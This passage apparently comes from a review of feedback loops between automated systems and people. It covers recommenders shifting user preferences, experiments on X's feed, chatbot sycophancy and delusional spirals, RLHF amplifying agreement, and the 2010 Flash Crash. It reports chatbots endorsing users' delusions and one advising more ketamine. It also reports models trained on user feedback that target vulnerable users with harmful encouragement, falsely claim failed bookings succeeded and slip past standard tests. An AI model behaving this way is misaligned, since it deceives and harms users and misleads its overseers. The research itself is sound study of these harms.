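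They tested learners on very small problems. In one, an agent plays repeated rounds against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. Always cooperating therefore earns more in the long run, but a learner that trains only on the current round's reward should never cooperate. This resembles Bob's case, where a sacrifice now brings a larger gain later. Simple learners almost never cooperated, so the incentive to cooperate stayed hidden.

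The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. Large populations often cooperated, although the reward was the same as before. Learners whose earlier moves had set up a good position scored better when the learners were compared, so selection favoured them.

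This could happen even when the comparison came after every round. An agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation is correlated with high scores even though it lowers the current score. Q-learning, a common learning method, had the same problem without any selection between learners. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time, although its settings gave future rewards no weight.

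Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site, assuming that seeing an article raises a reader's interest in its topic and that readers who like what they see come back more often. The site would change its readers under any training method, so the experiment tested whether the method made the change larger. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, readers' interests moved faster and further, and the mix of readers shifted faster. Within a few hundred steps, the audience had usually shrunk to a single type of reader. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit their effect on readers.

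As a remedy, the researchers tried rotating learners between separate copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed to benefit from the later effects of its own actions. This returned cooperation in the small tests to nearly its original level but did not work well on the simulated news site.

A/B tests also select between learners. If a test runs long enough for users to change, the winner may be the version that changed them most, even if every version was trained only on immediate clicks. This is an inference from toy problems, and Krueger and colleagues did not test a live platform.

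### Estimating preference shifts before deployment

Two years later, Carroll, Dragan and their co-authors proposed that companies should predict how a new recommender would change users before releasing it. In their method, a neural network learns to estimate each user's current preferences from records of what the user saw and chose. An assumed rule for how users choose then turns the estimate into a prediction of the next click. To test a new recommender, the company lets it select items for a simulated user, predicts which one the user would click, adds the result to the user's record and repeats.

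Predicting a shift does not show whether it is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues named two patterns they considered fairly safe, rather than trying to define bad shifts, and penalised recommenders for straying from them. In one pattern, users keep their initial preferences. In the other, preferences develop as they would under a recommender that picks items at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The penalised system still earns reward for engagement, but it earns just as much for content the user would have liked with her initial preferences, and just as much again for content she would have liked after using the random feed.

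They tested this on simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. All the users started in one region, and those who moved to certain other regions chose more predictably, which allowed higher engagement. The table gives the average total scores for the items users chose, judged by the preferences named at the top of each column. A negative score means that, by those preferences, the user would on balance have disliked the items.

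| Training | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term reward, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate reward, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term reward, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, long-term training produced the most engagement and drove users into one small region, far from where they had started. Training for immediate reward pushed them the same way, but less strongly. With the penalty, long-term training kept users much closer to the safe patterns and lost about 30% of the engagement. These systems learned directly from the simulated users, which no company could safely do with real people. But the penalty worked almost as well when the system trained only on the neural network's predictions of users' behavior.

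Part of the improvement in the last two columns follows from the training, because the penalised systems trained on those scores. The researchers also say that they chose the setup so that a long-term system would act on its incentive, so the simulation cannot be used to estimate how often real systems do. The random feed, which serves as a baseline, also moved users, but towards the opposite side from the trained recommenders.

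The 2024 paper, which shares three authors with the 2022 one, casts more doubt on such safe patterns. It shows that an objective based on how people would have developed without the system can still reward undesirable influence. Forbidding any departure from that development avoids the problem, but often leaves the system no option but to do nothing. This restriction also rules out help that a person would welcome, such as support in changing a habit.

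### Hostile posts on X

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. Later experiments on X (formerly Twitter) have measured a similar effect, changes in political feelings and opinions.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that changed the order of posts in real feeds during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a server, where a language model flagged political posts that had at least four of eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices.

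The study lasted ten days. The extension left every feed unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved flagged posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed. 1,256 people completed the study, 727 in the experiment that reduced hostile posts and 529 in the one that increased them. Exposure to flagged content fell by 91% in the first experiment and rose by 23% in the second.

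Participants rated their feelings towards people of the other party before and after the experiment, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group, and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years of the rise in hostility between US parties. But the 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17), so the true effects could be close to zero or almost twice the estimates. The final version appeared in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, gives its results as about two points in each direction.

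Short surveys inside the feed also found changes in mood. On a 100-point scale, anger was about five points lower when users saw fewer hostile posts and about five points higher when they saw more. The survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions, so these changes were probably brief. In the 2024 decision model, a passing burst of anger is a change in θ but not a preference shift.

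Like the Powermeter study, this experiment measures how people respond to what a system shows them. One would estimate the coefficient *a* in the two-equation example in a similar way. The researchers chose which posts to move, so the experiment does not show how X's own algorithm affects people. It also does not show how long the colder or warmer feelings lasted, because the last survey came the day after the experiment ended.

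### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied the algorithm as X had built it. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned US users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the study and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The researchers could therefore test the effect of switching the algorithm on for the first group and off for the second.

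Switching on the algorithmic feed moved political opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. An index of all the questions on policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The change seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

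Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The same index changed by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, even though this experiment had three times as many participants. Neither switch had a detectable effect on party identification, hostility between parties or well-being.

The accounts that people followed help to explain the difference. The algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and a follow remains after the algorithm is switched off. Gauthier and colleagues checked what these people's chronological feeds would have contained by the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm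 off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

The asymmetry may instead reflect differences between the participants. The researchers assigned feeds at random during the study, but participants had chosen their earlier feeds themselves. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and they may also have reacted differently to political content. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers acknowledge that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it.

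### Why removing a system is a poor baseline

The X experiment matters for any judgment that compares a system with its absence, because "without the algorithm" can mean either that the algorithm stops today or that it never ran. A user who has had the algorithmic feed for years may follow twenty activists whom she found through it. If X switches the algorithm off, she still follows them and may keep the opinions they encouraged. If the algorithm had never run, she might not have followed any of them. An experiment that removes the algorithm measures only what it would have added from then on, which can be zero even if its past effect was large.

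This casts doubt on a common reading of earlier null results as evidence that feeds had never influenced their users. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found much the same when they switched off X's algorithm, but switching it on did have an effect. The Meta study therefore leaves open whether the feeds had already influenced users, since it did not expose new users to the algorithm, and Facebook and Instagram differ from X.

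Another baseline is leaving a platform altogether, which also cuts the user off from the accounts she follows. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment. A similar experiment in 2020 suggested that deactivation reduced votes for Trump, but the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

The "do nothing" policy in the decision model applies from the first step, so it represents the case where the system never ran. Three quarters of participants already had X's algorithmic feed, so researchers can no longer observe what would have happened to them without it. Researchers can study people who have not yet used the system, as Gauthier and colleagues in effect did, but those people may differ from people who have.

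### Null results on filter bubbles

A filter bubble is a feed that shows a user mostly content she already agrees with. Gauthier and colleagues report that studies of YouTube's recommender and Google's search engine found little evidence of filter bubbles. This is evidence against the claim that recommendations steadily narrow what people see. But one of the YouTube studies, by Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), used bots to estimate the recommender's effect, and tests with bots cannot rule out an effect on human viewers. A feed can also change opinions without narrowing what people see. On X, the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts even for Democrats, from 5.4% to 9.3%.

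Experiments that tried to reduce polarisation by showing people more content from the other side have also had conflicting results. Piccardi and colleagues cite one that found a decrease and another that found an increase. They suggest that the tone of political content may matter more than which side it comes from. That would help explain why their targeted reordering affected hostility between parties when switching X's whole algorithm on or off did not.

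### Whether a feed acts on an incentive

The field experiments give good evidence that the content and order of a feed can change political attitudes, but much weaker evidence that a deployed recommender changes people because doing so increases later engagement. Posts in X's algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. A system could produce such a feed by ranking each post only by the response it was likely to get in the next few seconds, and the shift in opinions would then be a by-product.

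A system that pursued long-term influence might leave a more specific trace, which in Bob's case is a loss at the first step in return for later gains. Researchers could look for this by comparing two versions of a recommender that differ only in their planning horizon, to see whether the long-horizon version gets less engagement early on and recovers it from users whose preferences have changed. Neither X experiment made that comparison, and outsiders could hardly make it without the platform's help.

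It is also unclear whether making users more hostile would increase engagement. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but flagged posts drew no more than milder political ones. Changing how many hostile posts people saw had no statistically significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. This is only weak evidence that platforms have no incentive to make users more hostile, because the study could have missed a sizeable effect. The repost rate was 1.07% among people who saw more hostile posts and 0.52% in their control group, but the difference was not significant.

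It is also uncertain whether users' preferences changed, in the strict sense of what they want to see. The surveys went beyond clicks, but they measured feelings towards a party and opinions about public affairs. The follows on X are closer evidence, because people usually follow an account to see more of its posts. But they may still be following some accounts only because they haven't got round to removing them. Researchers could test for this by clearing the follow lists of users who had left the algorithmic feed and seeing which accounts they followed again.

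## Chatbots and users who reinforce each other's beliefs

Some people have become certain of delusional beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was living in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 such cases, and some have led to lawsuits.

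Researchers call this process a delusional spiral. The usual explanation is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and flatter them even when they are wrong. It can work through both loops. In the fast loop, a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, and the user returns with a stronger version. In the slow loop, users reward agreeable answers, and training makes later models more agreeable.

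### Four paths of influence in chat logs

Mehta and colleagues looked for the fast loop in 390,447 messages from 19 people who had shown delusional thinking while using chatbots. A language model checked each message for whether it endorsed a delusion, meaning an apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. It labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing one.

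Their statistical model treats each delusional message as a push that makes later ones more likely and then fades. For each path of influence, the model keeps a running total z, which it updates whenever the influenced party writes:

new z = e^(−λ) · (old z + number of new delusional messages)

Here λ sets how fast the influence fades. The model multiplies z by a strength β and adds the result to the logarithm of the odds that the message endorses a delusion. The half-life is the number of that party's messages over which the influence halves. The two odds columns below are calculated from these estimates and show the effect of one delusional message.

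| Path | Strength β | Half-life | Odds in next message | Odds in third message | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 1.06 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 1.10 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 1.7 | 1.09 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 1.5 | 0.39 |

A user's delusional message more than triples the odds that the chatbot's next message endorses a delusion, but this effect nearly disappears by the chatbot's third message. The chatbot's own delusional messages have a weaker initial effect on its later messages, but the effect lasts longer and builds up as new delusional messages add to it. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, this combined effect made the odds of delusion at least seven times higher. Users' own earlier messages had an effect that large in only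 2.8% of user messages.

A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so it can keep a delusion going by staying consistent with what it has already said. Mehta and colleagues therefore compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps turning after the user pushes it. They recommend testing whether chatbots avoid bad replies and whether they can recover after giving one.

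To test whether the chatbots influenced the users, the researchers refitted the model without the path from chatbot to user. This one-way model fitted significantly worse (χ² = 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). But with 180,921 user messages, even a small improvement in fit is statistically significant. Including the path raised the probability the model assigned to each user message's actual label by just under 1% on average.

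### Why better prediction does not prove influence

The comparison relies on Granger causality, an idea the economist Clive Granger published in 1969. One series of events Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other's future beyond what the other's own past allows. A falling barometer Granger-causes storms, but changing its reading would not prevent one. To show causation in the sense of a structural causal model, researchers would have to change the chatbot's replies and see whether the user's later messages changed too. Mehta and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to induce long delusional episodes for this purpose.

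Without such an experiment, a persistent topic remains a possible explanation for the pattern. If a conversation stays on a user's theory of faster-than-light travel for an hour, each party's messages will help to predict the other's, even if a sceptical reply would have made no difference to the user. A persistent topic could also explain part of the chatbot's apparent influence on itself.

Labeling errors may add to the problem. When the language model marked a user's message as delusional, human raters disagreed about a third of the time. The model also read the three preceding messages for context, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may have made it more likely to wrongly label the user's next message delusional, which would look like the chatbot influencing the user.

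The sample is also highly selected. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected logs from a support group, from people whom journalists had referred, and from volunteers who answered a survey about unintentional harm by chatbots. They left out logs without signs of delusion, and they had no comparison group of people who discussed similar ideas with a chatbot and stayed well. The data can therefore show how a spiral unfolds, but not how often chatbots cause one.

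Mehta and colleagues themselves describe a rival view, that the users' delusions would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot had written. Radio and television have long supplied the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. Contradicting a deluded person also often fails, so a more sceptical chatbot might not have helped. The two-way model's better fit is evidence that the chatbots did not merely echo their users. It is weaker evidence against the rival view as a whole, because a chatbot could influence someone's next few messages without affecting whether that person became ill.

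### Replaying the conversations with other chatbots

Researchers can safely intervene on the chatbot's side of the loop by using past conversations, because the new replies never reach a user. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested other models on 589 excerpts from 18 of these users' conversations. Each model received the original conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. The researchers scored the reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, then moved on to the next message in the original conversation.

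GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original chats, showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of its scored replies, compared with 15.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. Both models received the same user messages and earlier conversation, so the difference must come from the models and how their developers built them. GPT-4-turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, had a rate of 32.3%, so OpenAI had already built a model that behaved this way less often. However, GPT-4-turbo was poor at discouraging users from harming themselves or others. The rate in the original chats was 86.2%, but it is not comparable because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly.

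Moore and colleagues also varied how much of the earlier conversation a model received. When given 350 more messages, models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, after accounting for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. These results are experimental evidence that a long history changes a chatbot's replies, but they do not separate the effect of the user's messages from that of the chatbot's. A further experiment could do so by rewriting the chatbot's earlier replies and keeping the user's messages the same.

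### How a rational user can spiral

A spiral might seem to require a gullible or ill user. Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to show that it does not. Their simulated user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user gives an opinion on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. She chooses it at random in line with her beliefs, so if she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
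2. The bot draws two pieces of evidence. Each favours the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one piece. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports, or invents, whatever best supports the opinion she has just given. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

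Suppose vaccines are safe and she starts out 50% sure of it. She assumes the bot is impartial, so each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. If she receives twelve more misleading reports than accurate ones, she becomes over 99% sure vaccines are unsafe, because 1.5¹² is about 130. Chandra and colleagues count this as a catastrophic spiral if it happens within 100 rounds.

The chance is below 1% with an impartial bot and about one half with a bot that is always sycophantic. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each setting and found a significant increase even when the bot was sycophantic 10% of the time (π = 0.1). For comparison, they cite an estimate that leading chatbots are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time.

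The bot supports whichever opinion she gives, without favouring either side. If she first says that vaccines are dangerous, the bot's support raises her belief that they are from 50% to 60%, which makes her more likely to say it again. Two more such rounds raise her belief to 77%. When the researchers replaced this bot with one that invented evidence without regard to her opinion, she spiralled less often.

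#### Factual accuracy and warnings

Restricting the bot to true evidence reduces the problem, but a sycophantic bot can still choose which evidence to report. If she says vaccines are dangerous, at least one of the bot's two pieces of evidence will support her with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If she says they are safe, the bot will mislead her only when both pieces are misleading, with probability 0.4² = 0.16. At 50% confidence, she therefore gets misleading evidence 40% of the time, just as she would from an impartial bot, and she tends to move towards the truth. But once she is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, most reports from a fully sycophantic bot will support it. Receiving three more misleading reports than accurate ones is enough to take her past that point.

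A belief that reinforces itself in this way has two attractors, which are states the loop moves towards from nearby starting points. In the model in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), one of the two stable beliefs is delusional, and chance events can move a user from one to the other.

Warning a user that the bot may be sycophantic also helps. She estimates how often it is sycophantic while she learns about vaccines, and she spirals much less often than an unwarned user. If the bot invents evidence, her risk is higher than with an impartial bot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5, but it falls at higher values because constant agreement reveals the bot's bias. If the bot reports only true evidence, the bias is harder to detect, and her risk stays higher than with an impartial bot whenever π is 0.2 or more.

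The remaining risk is small. Probability theory implies that someone who understands how the bot works, and is uncertain only about π, has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood, averaged over the values of π she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues argue that small risks still matter when chatbots have so many users, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

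The paper's title is therefore a little misleading. In the model, the user who often spirals reasons perfectly but starts from a false assumption about the bot. Without that assumption, the user rarely spirals. The model shows that a spiral is not in itself evidence of irrationality or illness. It cannot show that real spirals happen this way, and it leaves out the friends, doctors and newspapers that might correct a real user's beliefs.

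#### A test with human participants

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar mechanism on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule, which was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess and received new examples. When the examples came from a random list that followed the rule, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When GPT-5.1 chose the examples without special instructions, only 5.9% did, and participants' confidence rose about as much as with a chatbot told to be sycophantic.

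Someone who guesses "numbers that increase by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 feels more certain despite having learned almost nothing. The experiment shows that a model's ordinary behaviour can have this effect on people who have done nothing unreasonable. However, the experiment used a five-minute puzzle, and participants could not look for evidence elsewhere.

### How training strengthens agreement

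Developers commonly train chatbots on human judgments of their answers. They first fit a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this increases agreement with false claims. In an idealised version of the training,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability · e^(t·r)

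where r is the answer's reward and t is how hard the developer trains. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 40% of the time and corrects it 60% of the time, and that agreement earns one more point of reward. At t = 1, agreement rises to 64%, and at t = 2 to 83%. If corrections earned more, the same training would make agreement rarer.

Shapira and colleagues trace the extra reward to bias already present in the human judgments. Training then amplifies that bias. The people who rate answers and the developer therefore both contribute to the result, but only the developer can choose t or apply the researchers' proposed remedy, which is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward.

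The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an example of this. In OpenAI's view, the update's changes, including a new reward signal from users' ratings, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process had no test for it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of those users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

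OpenAI used users' approval twice, first as a training signal for the update and then as a reason to release it. No single thumbs-up passes the but-for test, since the update would almost certainly have been the same without it. OpenAI's decision to release the update does pass, because users would otherwise have kept the previous version.

#### Training on simulated users

Researchers can isolate the effect of such ratings by simulating the users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on ratings from other language models that played the users. In one setting, users who felt tempted by drugs or violence gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. In another, a booking tool failed, and users gave bad ratings if the chatbot admitted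 the failure. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging the tempted users and telling the others that their failed bookings had gone through.

The researchers then changed the first setting so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, and encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect this behaviour.

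Safeguards only partly helped. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of making them. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the first setting, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests.

The experiments show that training on user feedback can lead a chatbot to behave harmfully towards some users without any developer asking for it. They can't show how common such behaviour is, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would rate each kind of answer. In the experiments, ratings from a few vulnerable users mainly changed how the chatbot treated similar users, whereas the GPT-4o update changed the answers that everyone received.

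### What flattering answers do to users

The chat logs could not show whether chatbots change their users, but experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots can. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The models took the writer's side in 51% of Reddit posts where the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

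The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight turns, people in the sycophantic group rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted their chatbot more. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the chatbot's agreement caused the difference. But the researchers measured what people thought and intended straight after one conversation, so the study doesn't show that sycophantic chatbots cause lasting delusions.

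*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people in four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed a personal topic every other day with a chatbot, which was sycophantic for one group, neutral for another and challenging for the third. The fourth group used no chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale) and came closer to preferring the chatbot to friends and family for advice. They did not spend less time with other people or become less intellectually humble. They also felt increasingly understood by the chatbot. It kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the change must have been in the users.

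The strongest contrary evidence is from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). Its 1,500 participants made choices in up to ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money or giving some to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The researchers also surveyed 249 experts, and 82% had predicted the reverse.

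The two results are compatible because the studies used different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a more critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared theirs with no chatbot. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, its moderating effect shrank, so flattery pushed people towards their initial leanings. On average, the useful information in the answers outweighed the flattery. A chatbot can therefore leave a user better informed than no chatbot would, but worse informed than a less flattering one. In a delusional conversation, there may be little useful information to outweigh the flattery.

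How sycophantic the slow loop makes chatbots depends on what users reward. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. But participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic version of a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be about as agreeable as users want. If so, retraining on ratings would keep sycophancy near its present level. The effects that Cheng and colleagues measured would remain, since their sycophantic chatbot was about as agreeable as leading commercial models. A few users may also reward much more agreement than the average user does, like the 2% whom the chatbot learned to single out in experiments by Williams and colleagues.

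## Trading and pricing agents that respond to one another

Trading programs influence one another because each order moves the price the others respond to. Many programs also react to the order book, the list of offers to buy or sell that nobody has yet accepted. An order can therefore change what other programs do even if it never leads to a trade.

When one user and one feed influence each other, removing either ends the loop, so each passes the but-for test. In a market, many agents can together cause an outcome that would have happened even if any one of them had been absent. Suppose ten programs each sell 100 contracts when the price falls by 1%, and buyers will take only 700 before the price collapses. A 1% dip sets off all ten programs, and the price collapses. The price would have held if any three programs had been absent, but none of the ten is a but-for cause, because the other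 nine would still have sold 900 contracts.

Now suppose that one of the ten programs sells at a dip of 0.5%, and its sale causes the 1% fall that makes the other nine sell. Removing that program would prevent the collapse, although it sold no more than the others did. Only that program counts as a cause under the but-for test.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered almost all of them in the next fifteen. No economic news explained the fall, which began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives the example of the consulting company Accenture, whose shares dropped from $39.98 to one cent within three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

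Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published the official report that autumn. According to the report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. Eastern time to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, were among the first buyers. Marron (2010) explains in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* that the selling raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster.

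The 9% rule implies a threshold for this feedback. As an illustration, suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute for their own reasons, and each contract the program sells adds m contracts to the volume as it passes from hand to hand. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, then in the next it sells

S′ = 0.09 · (10,000 + m·S)

With m = 1, the program's sales settle at 989 contracts a minute, and with m = 5, at 1,636. Once m is above 1/0.09, or about 11, sales keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell or the other traders stop. Contracts did change hands very fast that day. The report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, describes 14 seconds in which high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts and bought only about 200 more than they sold.

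By 2:45:28 p.m., offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then.

### Three suspects and three baselines

The official report names the large sale as the trigger. It implicitly compares what happened with the same nervous market without the sale, or with a selling program that took prices into account. The press identified the seller as the asset manager Waddell & Reed. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the company replied that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". One of the report's lessons, reprinted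 in the blog post *SEC-CFTC Issues Report on May 6, 2010* (2010), is that many traders withdrawing together can leave a market without buyers, even if one trader's withdrawal may not matter much.

Kirilenko and colleagues compared the high-frequency traders' behavior during the crash with their behavior on the three previous days. The relationship between price changes and the traders' holdings did not change significantly while prices fell. The traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. In early slides on *The Flash Crash*, the researchers wrote that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash".

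That conclusion doesn't follow from the comparison, because habitual behavior can still cause harm, as when a driver who always follows too closely hits the car in front. Shortly before the trading pause, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell much further at the same time. Comparing this with a scenario in which they kept those contracts might give a different answer. The published paper is more careful and describes this part of the analysis as "without making causal inferences, as prices and inventories are jointly determined".

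The third suspect was Navinder Sarao, who traded from London. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. His program kept four to six very large sell orders in the order book, at least three or four price steps away from the best offer, and moved them whenever the market came closer. The complaint notes that many automated systems look for an excess of sell orders and trade on it, so Sarao was exploiting the way these systems respond to other traders' orders.

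On the day of the 2010 flash crash, Navinder Sarao's orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the order book. His program cancelled them at 2:40 p.m., about a minute before the steepest fall began. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. The court found that without the spoof orders, other people would not have traded at the prices, amounts or times they did. This finding concerns distorted trades on at least 12 days, not the cause of the crash. Sarao also pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

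Aldrich and colleagues tested whether Sarao's orders were linked to the crash. Using the full order book, recorded to the millisecond, they found that orders placed as far from the current price as his had little or no relationship to later price movements. They concluded that he was probably not a but-for cause of the crash and could not have foreseen it. They could not rule out that some trading programs left the market in response to his orders, because their code is private.

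| Suspect | Baseline | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The sale of 75,000 contracts | The same market without the sale, or with a price-sensitive program | It triggered the crash |
| High-frequency traders | Their own trading on 3–5 May | They traded much as usual |
| Sarao's spoof orders | An order book with only genuine orders | They distorted prices, but the crash would probably have happened anyway |

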